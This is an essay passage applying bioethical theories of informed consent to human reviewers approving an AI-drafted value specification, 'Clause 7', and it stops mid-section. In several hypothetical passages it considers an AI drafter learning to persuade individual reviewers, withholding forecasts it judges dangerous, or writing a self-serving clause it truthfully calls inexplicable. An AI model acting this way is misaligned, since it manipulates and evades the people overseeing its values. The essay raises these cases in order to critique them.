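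Under the individual standard, the drafter would have to find out what each of the twelve reviewers cares about. One of them may think it wrong to weigh human lives by number at all. If the summary calls Clause 7 "a fair balance between generations", it doesn't tell her that the clause weighs lives by number, which would decide her vote. Another may care most about whether her small nation will still exist in 500 years, and want to know whether the drafter's population forecasts include it. An AI drafter has more time for these conversations than a surgeon does. But it would also learn from them how to persuade each reviewer, and the conversations would leave out the billions of people nobody interviewed.

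The *Montgomery* judgment combined the two patient-centred tests, and the same combination seems right here. The written summary should contain what any reasonable reviewer would want to know, and each reviewer should be able to ask about whatever else matters to her.

### Content, effects, process and limits

A summary of a clause can be accurate and still give reviewers nothing to decide on. *Three Moral Puzzles in Claude's Constitution*, published by the Prindle Institute, quotes the central aspiration of Anthropic's 84-page constitution, which is for Claude to be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent", and suggests that only the morally bankrupt would object. If nobody could object to a sentence, people's agreement with it does not help us learn which of many possible documents they would accept. The description "Clause 7 gives proper weight to future generations" has the same defect.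 A useful description has to include something a sensible person might reject.

Describing the clause's effects is harder. According to *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), people ordinarily consent for a particular purpose, with a reasonable understanding of the possible outcomes, and can withdraw. European data protection law is built on this model. In theory, a person agrees to listed uses of her data by a company she can identify, and the list lets her tell afterwards whether the company went beyond what she agreed to. The paper concludes that generative AI strains the concept of consent itself as well as its practical implementation. A Hugging Face essay, also titled *Can AI Be Consentful?*, calls part of the difficulty the "scope problem", in which people consent to infinite possibilities. Clause 7 has this problem because it lists no uses. The drafter could still disclose its forecasts,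 the results of any tests, and the date after which it considers those forecasts worthless.

Reviewers can easily follow an account of how the draft was made. They need to know who gave the drafter its task, what material it worked from and who paid for the work. They also need to know about discarded drafts. If the developer ran the drafter many times and submitted the version it liked best, the result partly reflects the developer's preferences, which is the kind of influence Yudkowsky wanted to limit.

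Finally, the drafter should admit what it cannot explain. In *Informed Consent, Error and Suspending Ignorance* (2022), Keren and Lev argue that disclosure exists mainly to prevent the kind of ignorance that undermines autonomy. They think consent can survive poor comprehension if the person knows that her comprehension is poor and withholds judgement accordingly. On this view, the twelve would gain more from one sentence, "You have not understood all of this clause, and I have found no way to explain the rest", than from two more pages of paraphrase. Without that sentence, they may mistake the summary for the whole clause, which would add a false belief to their ignorance.

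### Unknown risks and withheld ones

Bioethicists accept that people can consent despite a good deal of ignorance, depending on where it comes from. In an example from *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Miguel receives an experimental vaccine in a trial meant to discover new facts about its safety and efficacy. We typically think that he can validly consent even though nobody knows everything about the vaccine. His consent would not be valid if a researcher already knew that the vaccine damaged the liver and didn't tell him.

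This is slightly puzzling, because Miguel knows nothing about liver damage in either case. If ignorance alone were enough to undermine a decision, it would undermine both. One response is James Taylor's view, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises a person's autonomy in her decisions, although there may still be reason to give her access to the available information. Another is that Miguel agreed to take a vaccine whose side effects nobody yet knew. Only the honest trial fits that description, so only there did he agree to what the researchers actually did.

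On either explanation, shared ignorance has to be genuine. A researcher who skipped the animal tests cannot fairly tell Miguel that the effects on the liver are unknown, because she could have found out. The same is true of a developer who could have had the drafter run Clause 7 through ten thousand imagined futures but never asked it to.

"Nobody knows" is also a convenient answer for an AI company. A LessWrong post, *when the black box problem becomes the default message*, describes a 2026 conference talk in which the scholar Alondra Nelson argued that the AI industry seems to deliberately blur the line between what cannot be known about its technology and what companies know but withhold. A single product can be opaque for both reasons. According to *Legal and ethical principles governing the use of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a study of South African practice, medical AI is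 a "black box" partly because it is too complex for a person to comprehend and partly because developers protect their proprietary rights. If the developer tells the twelve that Clause 7 cannot be explained, they need an independent person to check whether this is true.

Doctors may sometimes withhold what they know. Patients who expect a side effect can develop it for that reason alone, which is called the nocebo effect. Most philosophers who have considered it support withholding some information when the harm is severe, predictable and otherwise unavoidable. An AI drafter could make a similar case for withholding a forecast of war in 2090, since publishing it might make the war more likely. But a doctor who withholds information answers to other doctors who can judge whether the danger was real, while only the drafter could judge whether publishing its forecast was dangerous.

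### Knowledge the drafter cannot pass on

Now suppose the drafter knows why Clause 7 has the form it has and sincerely wants to explain, but no human can understand any explanation it can devise. The doctrine of informed consent was not developed with this case in mind. Bioethicists do discuss risks that are too complicated to explain to a patient, but another doctor could understand those risks and object to the operation.

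The case differs from an unknown risk, where nobody has the knowledge, so nobody can exploit it. Here, a drafter with bad aims could write a clause that served those aims and truthfully report that people would not be able to follow its reasons. The case still resembles an unknown risk in some ways. The drafter conceals nothing and can hardly have a duty to do the impossible, and the twelve already know as much as any human could.

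The other comparison is with a doctor who explains a prognosis in obscure Latin. She may do it to keep the patient hopeful, or only to impress him, though she foresees that he won't understand. The encyclopedia entry counts both as deceit. Both are wrong because she could have used plain words, whereas Clause 7 can't be put in plain words.

But a doctor doesn't choose how hard a disease is to explain, whereas the drafter chose this clause and could perhaps have proposed a simpler rule for weighing one generation against another. If a simpler rule would have worked nearly as well, proposing the inexplicable one comes close to choosing to write the clause in Latin. So the drafter should also disclose the best alternative it can fully explain, and what it thinks people would lose by adopting that instead. If the loss is small, the reviewers have good reason to take the simple rule. If the drafter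 predicts that the simple rule will end in human extinction, the choice is much harder, and the reviewers have only the drafter's word for that prediction.

The fluent summary is in one respect worse than an explanation in Latin, because a patient who hears Latin at least knows that he hasn't understood. The twelve reviewers read two clear pages, found them sensible and had no such warning. If the drafter tells them plainly that they can't understand its reasons, they can accept the clause knowing this, roughly as Miguel accepted a vaccine with unknown effects. But nobody knew the vaccine's effects, whereas the reviewers would be relying on the drafter's knowledge. If the drafter gives them only the summary, they are closer to the patient who hears Latin.

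### Steinberg's argument from radical ignorance

Even if the reviewers understood every word and the drafter hid nothing, the AI system that applies Clause 7 could change after the vote. The philosopher Etye Steinberg discusses this problem in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024), starting from the terms and conditions that people accept to use AI products. Because some AI systems can now change how they operate over time, people cannot know when they consent what they are agreeing to for the future. Steinberg calls this radical ignorance and concludes that informed consent to certain kinds of AI is impossible.

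Steinberg points out that radical ignorance also exists outside AI, in settings where people nevertheless seem able to give informed consent. Exploratory surgery is a plausible example, because neither patient nor surgeon knows what the surgeon will find. If the same ignorance undermines consent in one setting but not in another, something else must make the difference. Steinberg argues that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed under certain institutional conditions that protect people's autonomy. In a short account of his research, he calls these conditions "background, institutional, autonomy-protecting norms". Someone who understands them can design practical ways to foster valid consent where it is missing.

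Research on human subjects suggests what these conditions might be. One is the right to withdraw. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* recommends that AI draw on a research model that includes this right. Another is outside review of consent procedures, which federally funded studies in the United States usually need. Miguel does not know what the vaccine will do, but people who understand vaccines have examined the plan, and he can leave the study if he hears bad news.

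One could object that these institutions make Miguel safe without making his consent valid. A well-run trial can protect a volunteer who understands little, but protecting her is not the same as having her permission. Steinberg's best reply is probably that the conditions must protect autonomy as well as welfare. The right to leave does this, because someone who could not know the facts at first can still decide once she knows them.

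Few such institutions exist for approving values. Today's AI developers collect outside comments on their value specifications and then decide for themselves what to do with them. Yudkowsky's Last Judge gives a single yes or no and cannot take it back later. People could create a review board and a right of repeal, but neither would work as it does in medicine. The experts who review a vaccine trial can read its plan, but a board for Clause 7 might understand it no better than the twelve do. Miguel's bad news would arrive within months or years, while most effects of Clause 7 would arrive long after everyone who voted on it had died.

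An expiry date might help a little. If the clause lapsed after ten years unless a new panel renewed it, that panel would know how the system had changed and what it had done so far. The panel would still not know the clause's long-term effects, such as what it does to people in the year 2500.

### What doctors tell patients about opaque AI

The nearest existing practice is in hospitals, where doctors increasingly take advice from AI systems that neither they nor their patients can fully explain. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a prostate cancer patient whose doctor recommends surgery over active surveillance, and asked what such patients should be told about the use of AI. In Cohen's view, the legal duty to disclose is likely to be among its strongest when the doctor has no good grounds to believe the AI's recommendation is correct.

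Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, agree that a reasonable patient would want to know this. But they argue that if a doctor has credible reason to think a tool is faulty, asking the patient's permission does not make using it acceptable. They say a health system must first show that a tool is safe, effective and equitable, and only then ask whether patients should have a choice about its use. A patient can reasonably choose whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before a therapy appointment. She typically cannot opt out of an automatic sepsis-risk warning built into the medical records, and such a tool needs rigorous standards instead of consent.

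So the developer cannot deal with its doubts about the draft's Clause 7 by describing them fully and holding a vote. Disclosing a weakness helps reviewers refuse, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. Clause 7 is also more like the sepsis warning than the chatbot, because nobody could opt out of it.

Doctors do not agree on when to mention AI. In focus groups reported in *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales*, health professionals thought that patients need not consent to AI if it only helps a clinician make the decision. One compared this to not citing every source. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, on colorectal surgery, makes the stricter recommendation that surgeons must obtain consent for generative AI wherever it affects a patient's self-determination, and should record consent separately for treatment, for use of data and for the development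 of AI tools. It adds that surgeons cannot delegate their legal and ethical duty of informed consent to an AI system. The twelve got their summary of Clause 7 from the AI that drafted it, which breaks this rule.

The Welsh professionals' argument depends on a clinician who can overrule the machine. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) examines systems in sub-Saharan Africa that work without one. In Tanzania, a program called CAD4TB looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. In an early validation study, it gave a patient with the disease a higher score than a patient without it about 84 per cent of the time. Health services use such programs because radiologists are scarce, so a patient may get a result that no clinician has checked. According to Brown and Yamoah, nobody tells these patients that an AI system read the X-ray or how often it errs, and they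 have no formal way to ask for a human check.

Brown and Yamoah distinguish two failures: even a program's developers may be unable to interpret how it reaches its result, and nobody tells the patient that a program is involved. Fixing the second requires no scientific progress. They propose that patients should know when an autonomous system is acting on them, that a person should always be able to override it, and that explanations should suit the people who receive them. They work from published documents and note that nobody has systematically studied how patients in the region understand these systems. The developer of Clause 7 could easily meet the first demand. A human override would be much less useful, because the humans would not know when to use it.

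None of this is a settled practice that reviewers could copy. *Informed Consent in AI-Augmented Dentistry and Dental Research*, a literature review, found that most publications offer general principles without concrete guidance for the clinic, and that dentists lack good ways to communicate AI's limitations and uncertainty. Because fully disclosing how a system works may not be possible, the South African radiology study falls back on "sufficient" information, which is sensible but leaves open what the information must be sufficient for.

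### When longer disclosure lowers understanding

A cautious drafter might respond by disclosing everything. If it attached ten pages of explanation to each page of the draft, the reviewers would have 4,400 pages to read in their month, about 147 a day. They would skim, and they might miss an explanation of Clause 7 that they could have understood.

Hospitals have already made the mistake of disclosing too much at once. Spector-Bagdady and London describe consent forms that cover billing, security and state-mandated notices before they get to the treatment, and are so long and complex that patients rarely read or understand them. Patients usually get these forms on arrival and must accept everything in them or go without care at that clinic. According to *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on the ethics of social robots, people often assume that having information is enough for informed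 consent, but a person must also be able to internalise it.

Full disclosure can conflict with intelligible disclosure, so a drafter that wants its reviewers to understand may have to leave out something serious. In medicine, a consent form that lists every very serious risk can become too long to take in. If comprehension were the only point of disclosure, the doctor should drop some of the risks. Most of us would hesitate to tell her to do so, which suggests that disclosure has other purposes, such as transparency and accountability. A risk listed on page 90 may not help the patient decide, but it creates a record that her lawyer, a journalist or another doctor can use.

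These two aims require two documents. The developer can publish the notation, test results, discarded drafts and forecasts, and give the reviewers a few pages that they can absorb. But whoever writes the short document decides what the reviewers will think about, so the drafter should not write it alone. A critic with access to the full record should write a rival version of the same length.

For Clause 7, the short document could show how the actual rule handles the choice between a million people now and a hundred million later. It could also include the cases the critic found most disturbing, the best simple alternative, and the terms of repeal. Using two documents works for a draft that is merely long, but it helps much less with a clause whose reasons no human can follow, because the critic could then put little more than a warning in the rival version.

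## Whether valid consent requires understanding

Suppose the developer discloses everything it can. It publishes the full record, a hostile critic writes a rival summary, and both summaries warn that nobody has found a way to explain the reasons for Clause 7. The twelve reviewers read it all, ask their questions and vote yes. They still do not understand the clause. A short argument seems to show that their yes is not valid consent:

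1. Valid consent is an autonomous authorisation.
2. An authorisation is autonomous only if the person substantially understands what she is authorising.
3. The reviewers do not substantially understand the draft.
4. So their approval is not valid consent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise. Bioethicists mostly argue about the second.

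### Authorising an operation and going along with it

The first two premises come from *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), in which the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish authorising a procedure from merely complying with it. A patient who lets a nurse wheel her into the operating theatre because that is what happens in hospitals has only complied. She authorises the operation when she takes responsibility for it and gives the surgeon her authority to carry it out. Faden and Beauchamp think she can do this only if she acts intentionally, with substantial understanding, and substantially free from other people's control.

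Substantial understanding need not be complete, but the patient has to grasp the facts she would consider relevant to her decision. *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum 2013), which argues against Faden and Beauchamp, notes that they also want doctor and patient to share an understanding of what she is authorising. If a man thinks he is agreeing to a biopsy and the surgeon plans to remove the whole gland, his signature does not authorise the removal. On this view of consent, the second premise is hard to reject, because people cannot take responsibility for something if they have no idea what it is.

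Hospitals and courts also use "consent" to mean what Faden and Beauchamp call institutionally effective consent, which is whatever satisfies the institution's rules. They distinguish this from autonomous authorisation. A fifteen-year-old may understand a treatment and freely authorise it although the law does not let her consent alone. An adult may satisfy the hospital by signing a form she has not read, without autonomously authorising anything. There can be good reasons for such rules, since a clerk can check a signature more easily than a state of mind, but Faden and Beauchamp still treat autonomous authorisation as the standard for judging them. American research regulations require less. As Bromwich and Millum read them, researchers must give people a sufficient opportunity to consider whether to take part, but participants need not understand everything they are told.

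Ratification is designed to take effect under an institution's rules. If the project's charter provides that nine yes votes put the draft into effect, they do so whatever the voters understood. A developer who then announced that the reviewers had consented would be right in the institutional sense, but most of the public would take the announcement to mean that the reviewers understood what they approved.

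The third premise seems defensible even though the twelve reviewers understand most of the draft, which might count as understanding a substantial part of it. Someone who understands every page of a loan agreement except the one that sets the interest does not substantially understand the loan, and Clause 7 applies so widely that it may matter more than all the plain clauses together. If the developer held a separate vote on the plain clauses, the argument would not undermine the reviewers' consent to the clause on honesty, provided Clause 7 could not override it.

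### A fair chance to understand

Many competent adults misunderstand important facts about the clinical trials they have joined, so a strict reading of the second premise would invalidate consent that ethics committees accept every day. Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, which shares its title with his 2003 *Lancet* article making the same case, thinks this is the most important objection to requiring comprehension, because researchers would have to close many ethical studies. He also thinks that defenders of the requirement mistake an ideal for a minimum, and that they make researchers solely responsible for comprehension when participants share that responsibility. In his view, researchers must try to make people understand, but the consent can be valid if they fail.

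Experts seem willing to accept some consent without full understanding. *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) describes a panel that agreed on the facts a person must understand before donating to a biobank, a store of tissue samples for research. The panel then learned that a third of potential donors still misunderstood some of those facts after a second explanation. For several of the facts, more than 30 per cent of the panel were unwilling to exclude donors who had not understood them. Donating to a biobank is low-risk, and people do relax principles that become inconvenient, so the panel's response may not show that comprehension is unnecessary.

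Sreenivasan's leniency also depends on other protections. As Millum and Bromwich report his view, when independent assessors have found that a trial offers its participants a favourable balance of risk and direct benefit, a participant needs to understand only what consenting means and, in outline, what will happen to her, such as injections. She needs to understand so little because someone competent has already looked after her interests. There may be no one competent to do this for Clause 7.

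It is also unclear whether the reviewers had a fair opportunity to understand the clause. A patient who daydreams through a clear explanation had an opportunity and wasted it. The twelve reviewers paid attention, but nothing they could have done in their month would have let them follow the clause. If the drafter provided an opportunity by giving the best explanation there is, then "opportunity" means only that nobody is to blame, and a person can fail to authorise something even when nobody is to blame.

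Frank Miller and Alan Wertheimer reject the first premise instead. On their "fair transaction" account, a researcher may proceed if she has treated the participant fairly and responds reasonably to his expression of consent, even if that consent is not an autonomous authorisation. In ordinary commerce, someone who buys a second-hand car from a seller who answered all her questions honestly owns the car even if she doesn't understand how it works. In PRIMR's *Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*, the director of an American association for research ethics recalls that Wertheimer once wrote to remind her office that bioethicists disagree about whether consent is invalid when the person doesn't understand.

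The fair-transaction account is the most favorable to treating the reviewers' consent as valid. The developer has told them everything it can, nobody has cheated them, and it may be reasonable to accept their approval. But fairness in a sale between an expert and a novice usually depends on whether the novice can get a second opinion, as a car buyer can from a mechanic. The account also concerns only fairness between the two parties, and the people Clause 7 would affect most have no part in the vote.

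### Fraud, and the little that a person must understand

Bromwich and Millum think the main purpose of disclosure is to stop the researcher from controlling the participant's decision, whereas most writers assume it is to help the participant understand. If a researcher leaves out a fact that she knows and has reason to think would matter to the participant, she has partly made the decision for him. They call this fraudulent disclosure, even if she means no harm.

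In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients to find out how fast a weakened body would reject them. The doctor who asked for consent described the injection as a skin test for immunity or resistance. The researchers didn't mention cancer because they believed the cells were harmless and the word would cause needless fear. But if they expected the word to frighten patients, they had reason to think that some would refuse on hearing it, so they were obliged to say it.

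Bromwich and Millum then pose a dilemma for anyone who holds that a participant must understand everything a researcher must disclose. The natural reason for this requirement is that the participant cannot know what he is consenting to unless he knows all the facts relevant to the decision. But nobody knows all the relevant facts about an untested drug, so nobody could consent to take one. The defender can instead require the participant to understand only the relevant facts that the researcher knows. This makes consent possible again, but it abandons the original reason. Whether the participant knows what he is agreeing to depends on his own mind and on the act, and it is hard to see how what the researcher knows could make a difference. The fraud account does explain why the researcher's knowledge matters, since she can control the participant only by withholding facts that she has.

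This seems to me a good argument against making the two lists identical.

 

Bromwich and Millum's argument does less damage to Faden and Beauchamp's premise, because Faden and Beauchamp could require substantial understanding of a core of facts without matching that core to the researcher's list. Bromwich and Millum accept that consent is not valid when a person understands nothing, so they disagree with Faden and Beauchamp about how much she must understand.

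In their 2021 paper, Millum and Bromwich argue that valid consent requires very little understanding. A person must understand that someone is asking for her consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. The last requires knowing what her consent would allow the other party to do that he may not do already. A patient who agrees to a blood test, for example, knows that a nurse will put a thin needle into her arm and take a small quantity of blood, so her consent does not allow him to take two pints. On this view, she need not know the test's risks or purpose. She can ask about the risks of a procedure only if she already knows what the procedure is, so knowing the risks is not part of knowing what she is consenting to. Likewise, a man can consent to lend a friend his car for an hour without knowing why she wants it.

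The reviewers know that they are voting and how to vote, but they may not know what they are permitting. They could say that an AI system will weigh present people against future people by the rule in Clause 7. A blood test is a particular act, whatever its effects turn out to be, but Clause 7 is a rule for selecting acts, perhaps thousands of them, by a method the reviewers cannot follow. Approving it is closer to telling a surgeon to do whatever an attached document prescribes, when the document is in a language they cannot read. The twelve may therefore fail even the least demanding test of consent.

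People give permissions whose details they cannot foresee. A woman who hands her savings to a fund manager permits many trades she knows nothing about, but she knows that he may trade only with those savings and may not sell her house. The developer could set similar limits on Clause 7 in plain language, for example that the system may never use the clause to justify killing anyone or to cut food supplies below a stated level. The reviewers would still not understand the rule, but they would understand the limits of what they were permitting, and Millum and Bromwich's test might require no more than that.

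### The case for requiring more

The legal scholar Alexander Capron held that comprehension must be essential, because disclosure would otherwise be pointless. Sreenivasan answers that researchers can have a duty to aim at comprehension without a duty to achieve it. In *An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving ‘understanding’ in informed consent*, Bossert and Strech (2017) argue instead that consent protects people's autonomy and keeps the public's trust only if people understand. They distinguish objective understanding, which is correct knowledge of certain facts after reading a consent document, from subjective understanding, which is the reader's impression of having understood. The twelve could do well on both by answering every question about the two-page summary correctly and feeling sure of themselves, without understanding the clause it describes. Anyone who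 wants comprehension to protect them has to test their grasp of the clause as well as the summary.

Chwang, in *A Puzzle about Consent in Research and in Practice*, proposes that what a doctor or researcher must disclose for valid consent depends on what the person needs to know to decide. This works well for the reviewer who objects to weighing lives by number, since one fact settles her vote. But a reviewer who cares about nothing that happens after his own death needs to know almost nothing about the year 2500, so by his own standards his consent could be fully informed. Faden and Beauchamp face the same difficulty, since they also tie the relevant facts to the person's own concerns. In surgery this is harmless, because an indifferent patient puts only herself at risk. A panel chosen to approve values for everybody would need a rule that also counts as relevant the facts that would matter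 to the people affected.

Writers who reject the comprehension requirement still tend to keep part of it. Kaye (2020), in *Why ‘understanding’ of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research*, considers women invited into trials during emergencies in childbirth, when there may be no time for a detailed explanation. He concludes that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid consent and must be weighed against other values. Yet he also thinks that participants need to know that a trial exists because something is uncertain, that it involves an experiment, and that it may not benefit them. These two claims are in some tension, though perhaps he means that participants need not understand the details, such as how researchers assign people to treatments at random.

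Rejecting the second premise does not by itself show that the reviewers' approval is valid. Taylor denies that ignorance compromises a person's autonomy, but he thinks it can undermine her consent. He holds that a person needs to know more to consent to a treatment than to be autonomous with respect to her consent. On his view, the twelve reviewers may have voted autonomously without consenting.

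Shlomo Cohen (2011) found another kind of gap, which he compares to the Gettier problem. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a person can have a true, well-supported belief that is right only by luck, and we hesitate to call such a belief knowledge. Cohen describes patients who receive the relevant information and decide freely, but whose decision has nothing to do with the information. One remedy he considers is to require explicitly that the information and the decision be causally connected. This requirement would be demanding for any panel. Under it, a mathematician who understood every line of Clause 7 but voted yes only because she wanted to get home would not have given informed consent either.

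### Error and acknowledged ignorance

Keren and Lev keep the first premise and revise the second. They distinguish two kinds of ignorance. A person is in error if she believes something false, and in "suspending ignorance" if she has considered the question and believes neither answer. For example, two patients might get the same new implant, which will fail within ten years. One believes it will last for life. The other has asked how long it will last, learned that nobody can tell him, and formed no opinion. Keren and Lev think that only the first patient's ignorance threatens her consent.

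Their reason is that people can allow for a gap in their knowledge if they know about it. The second patient can wait, choose an older implant, or decide to take the chance. The first cannot allow for her mistake, because nobody can hold a belief while knowing it is false. Knowing that she is fallible in general does not help. If it did, any patient who learned that people make mistakes would be fit to consent to anything. But not every error matters. If she is wrong about an alternative treatment that she would have rejected anyway, her consent can still be valid.

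This account fits the reviewers better than the others. Anyone who mistook the fluent summary for the whole clause was in error, but once both summaries carry a warning, the twelve reviewers can suspend judgement about what the clause will do and vote with that uncertainty in mind. Some would vote no for that reason, and the warning should have that effect.

The account has trouble with questions that the reviewers cannot ask. To suspend judgement on a question, a person must have considered it. The twelve can wonder whether Clause 7 favours large nations over small ones, but not about an effect for which they have no concept, just as Conitzer's ants could not wonder about anteater farms. Taylor gives the example of an eighteenth-century surgeon who does not know how to sterilise his theatre because he has no concept of sterilisation. Keren and Lev leave this deeper kind of ignorance for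 later work. A reviewer might try to allow for it by reminding herself that the clause may have effects she cannot conceive of, but that resembles the general awareness of fallibility that Keren and Lev think is not enough to make up for an error.

### Transformative experience

Some medical choices lead to experiences that no explanation could convey. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), discusses experiences, such as having a first child, that radically change what a person knows or who she is, including her values and deepest preferences. Santa Clara University's *Transformative Experiences* gives the example of becoming blind. A doctor can tell a patient how likely she is to lose her sight, but not what blindness would be like for her, since she would in some respects be a different person.

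If the second premise required people to understand what such a life is like from the inside, nobody could consent to much of ordinary medicine. So the premise's defenders should say that substantial understanding covers what the doctor will do and the likely results, but not how the results will feel. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like, since they can't estimate how good it would be.

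Consent to psychedelic therapy raises this problem sharply. Patients take a drug such as psilocybin, the active substance in "magic mushrooms", with support from a therapist. Many say afterwards that they cannot put the experience into words, and some report lasting changes in what they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Villiger (2024) and Kious, Peterson and McGuire (2024) for the view that consent remains valid if the person knows that her understanding is poor and still prefers to go ahead. This is close to Keren and Lev's position but gives more weight to the preference. For example, a woman whose depression has resisted every other treatment may reasonably prefer a change she cannot picture to remaining depressed.

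The reviewers might say the same of Clause 7 if the alternative were bad enough and they knew it well. Otherwise they are worse off than the patient. She cannot know how the therapy will feel or what it will make of her, but she can read about other people's sessions and talk to former patients, and a therapist can tell her what drug she will get, at what dose and for how many hours. Nobody has ever lived under Clause 7, and the twelve reviewers do not know what the system will do. If living under the clause changes people's values, it will change them most in people born later, who will never have had a chance to prefer it.

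### Four cases compared

Four cases show how the accounts differ. The first comes from Bromwich and Millum. Dawn has asthma, lives near a reputable hospital and signs up for a short study that pays up to $260. The consent form is easy to read, but after two minutes she gets bored and goes back to daytime television. When the researcher offers to answer questions, she says it all seems straightforward and signs. In the second case, a doctor explains a treatment clearly and completely in Latin to a patient who knows no Latin. In the third, a surgeon writes down what he intends to do, seals the page in an envelope, and asks the patient to sign the outside without opening it. In the fourth, the reviewers vote on Clause 7 after receiving the warning.

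| Account | Dawn ignores a clear form | Doctor explains in Latin | Patient signs a sealed envelope | Reviewers approve Clause 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous authorisation (Faden and Beauchamp) | Invalid, unless she already knew enough | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Fair opportunity (Sreenivasan) | Valid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid, unless independent assessors can vouch for the clause |
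| Fair transaction (Miller and Wertheimer) | Valid | Invalid, because the doctor acted unfairly | Invalid, unless there was a fair reason for the seal | Possibly valid |
| Fraud and minimal understanding (Bromwich and Millum) | Probably valid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid, unless they understand the limits of what they permit |
| Error and acknowledged ignorance (Keren and Lev) | Valid, if no false belief decided it | Unclear | Invalid | Possibly valid |

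Only some of these verdicts are the philosophers' own, and the rest are inferences from what they wrote. Bromwich and Millum say that Dawn's consent may be perfectly valid, though she may have made a poor decision. They compare her with Gabriel, who has been in half a dozen trials and stops reading because he trusts the doctor's judgement more than his own. They accept his consent too, though whether such trust can replace understanding is a separate question. They would treat the doctor who speaks Latin like a researcher who explains a study in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish. In both cases the listener might as well have heard nothing, and the person asking for consent controls the decision.

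The Latin case is awkward for Keren and Lev. If the patient knows that he has not understood the doctor and forms no opinion about what was said, he is not in error, so his consent looks valid on their account, although the doctor has plainly wronged him. But most patients would probably assume that a calm doctor had said nothing alarming, which may be false. Keren and Lev can also accept that withholding information sometimes invalidates consent for the reason Bromwich and Millum give, and so combine the two accounts.

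All five accounts reject the sealed envelope, but for different reasons. The patient is not mistaken about anything, and nobody has lied to her, but she has no idea which act she has permitted, and even the most permissive writers require that much. Suppose instead that she knew which operation she was permitting and the surgeon had sealed only its risks. Bromwich and Millum discuss a similar case, in which a researcher is paid to sign a contract that forbids her to reveal a drug's risks, and openly tells volunteers that she cannot reveal them. They still object, because she already had a duty to disclose the risks and should not have signed. They judge a privacy case differently, in which a volunteer who has vowed never to support adulterers asks whether the researcher or her colleague has been unfaithful. They think the researcher may decline to answer, as long as she makes clear that she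 is withholding something.

So being open about a gap excuses it only if there was a good reason for the gap. A developer that passed over a workable simple rule resembles the researcher who signed the contract, because it honestly warned the reviewers about a gap it should not have created.

### What a valid approval would take

The developer would have the best chance of obtaining valid consent if it could show that no rule that could be explained came close to Clause 7's results, put plain limits on what the clause can permit, and warned the reviewers about everything they did not understand. The reviewers would then have to approve the clause while suspending judgement about those parts. Miller and Wertheimer could call the approval valid, since everyone had dealt fairly with the reviewers. So could Keren and Lev, as long as no false belief had decided the vote, and Bromwich and Millum,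 if the reviewers could learn enough from the limits about what they were permitting. Sreenivasan would probably still want someone independent to confirm that the clause served the people it affected. Faden and Beauchamp would not call the approval valid, and on their account the developer should describe it only as institutionally effective consent. Even on the permissive accounts, the twelve reviewers would have given permission only on their own behalf.

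Valid consent would not settle whether the developer should go ahead. Millum and Bromwich make this point with the example of Billy, who is about to join a trial of a surgically implanted brain device for severe epilepsy. The doctor explains the trial properly, but Billy stares out of the window, barely skims the form and asks nothing. He knows that surgeons will open his skull and put something in, so his consent may be valid, but enrolling him still seems wrong. Researchers also have a duty to help people make good decisions. This duty is usually weaker than the duty to get valid consent and may hardly matter in a study with almost no risk, but it grows with the stakes. It would be about as strong as it can get for a clause that would govern the treatment of everyone now alive and everyone born later, and the developer could not meet it by pointing out that the reviewers knew they did not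 understand the clause.

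## How much people understand of what they approve

For more than half a century, researchers have tested how well people understand what they consent to. In 1969 Epstein and Lasagna gave 44 hospital employees either the usual version of a consent form or a shorter one, then asked them questions about it. Readers of the usual form got 45 per cent right and readers of the shorter one got 67 per cent, according to *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013). Researchers have since run hundreds of similar tests, but none on people approving a value specification drafted by an AI system, so the evidence has to come from patients, trial volunteers and people who check the answers of AI models.

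### What trial participants know

The best overall figures are the averages in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015), which pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of people. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) used stricter criteria and kept only 14 of 4,263 articles, all of which asked factual questions and published the questionnaire. Those 14 studies show how widely individual results can vary.

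| What participants had to understand | Pooled share who understood (Tam and colleagues) | Lowest and highest results (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska) |
|---|---|---|
| They may leave the study at any time | 75.8% | 63% to 100% |
| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7% | 54% to 96% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | 7% to 100% |
| Some people may get a placebo, a dummy treatment | 53.3% | 13% to 87% |
| Chance decides who gets which treatment (randomisation) | 52.1% | 10% to 96% |

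Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude that only a small minority of participants understood placebos, randomisation and risks. But in most of the studies in their table that covered randomisation, about half the participants or more understood it. Their conclusion fits the table better if it refers to participants who understood everything at once. An earlier review that Tam and colleagues cite put that share at around 50 per cent for surgery and trials combined.

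Tam and colleagues expected understanding to have improved over thirty years, and it had not, on any component. They could not say why. People may already understand as much as they are going to, trials may have become harder to explain, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or the data may be too thin to show a gain. (PLoS ONE published a newer meta-analysis in 2024 and withdrew it the next year with a notice headed *Retraction* (2025), so the 2015 figures remain the ones to use.)

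### Taking research for treatment

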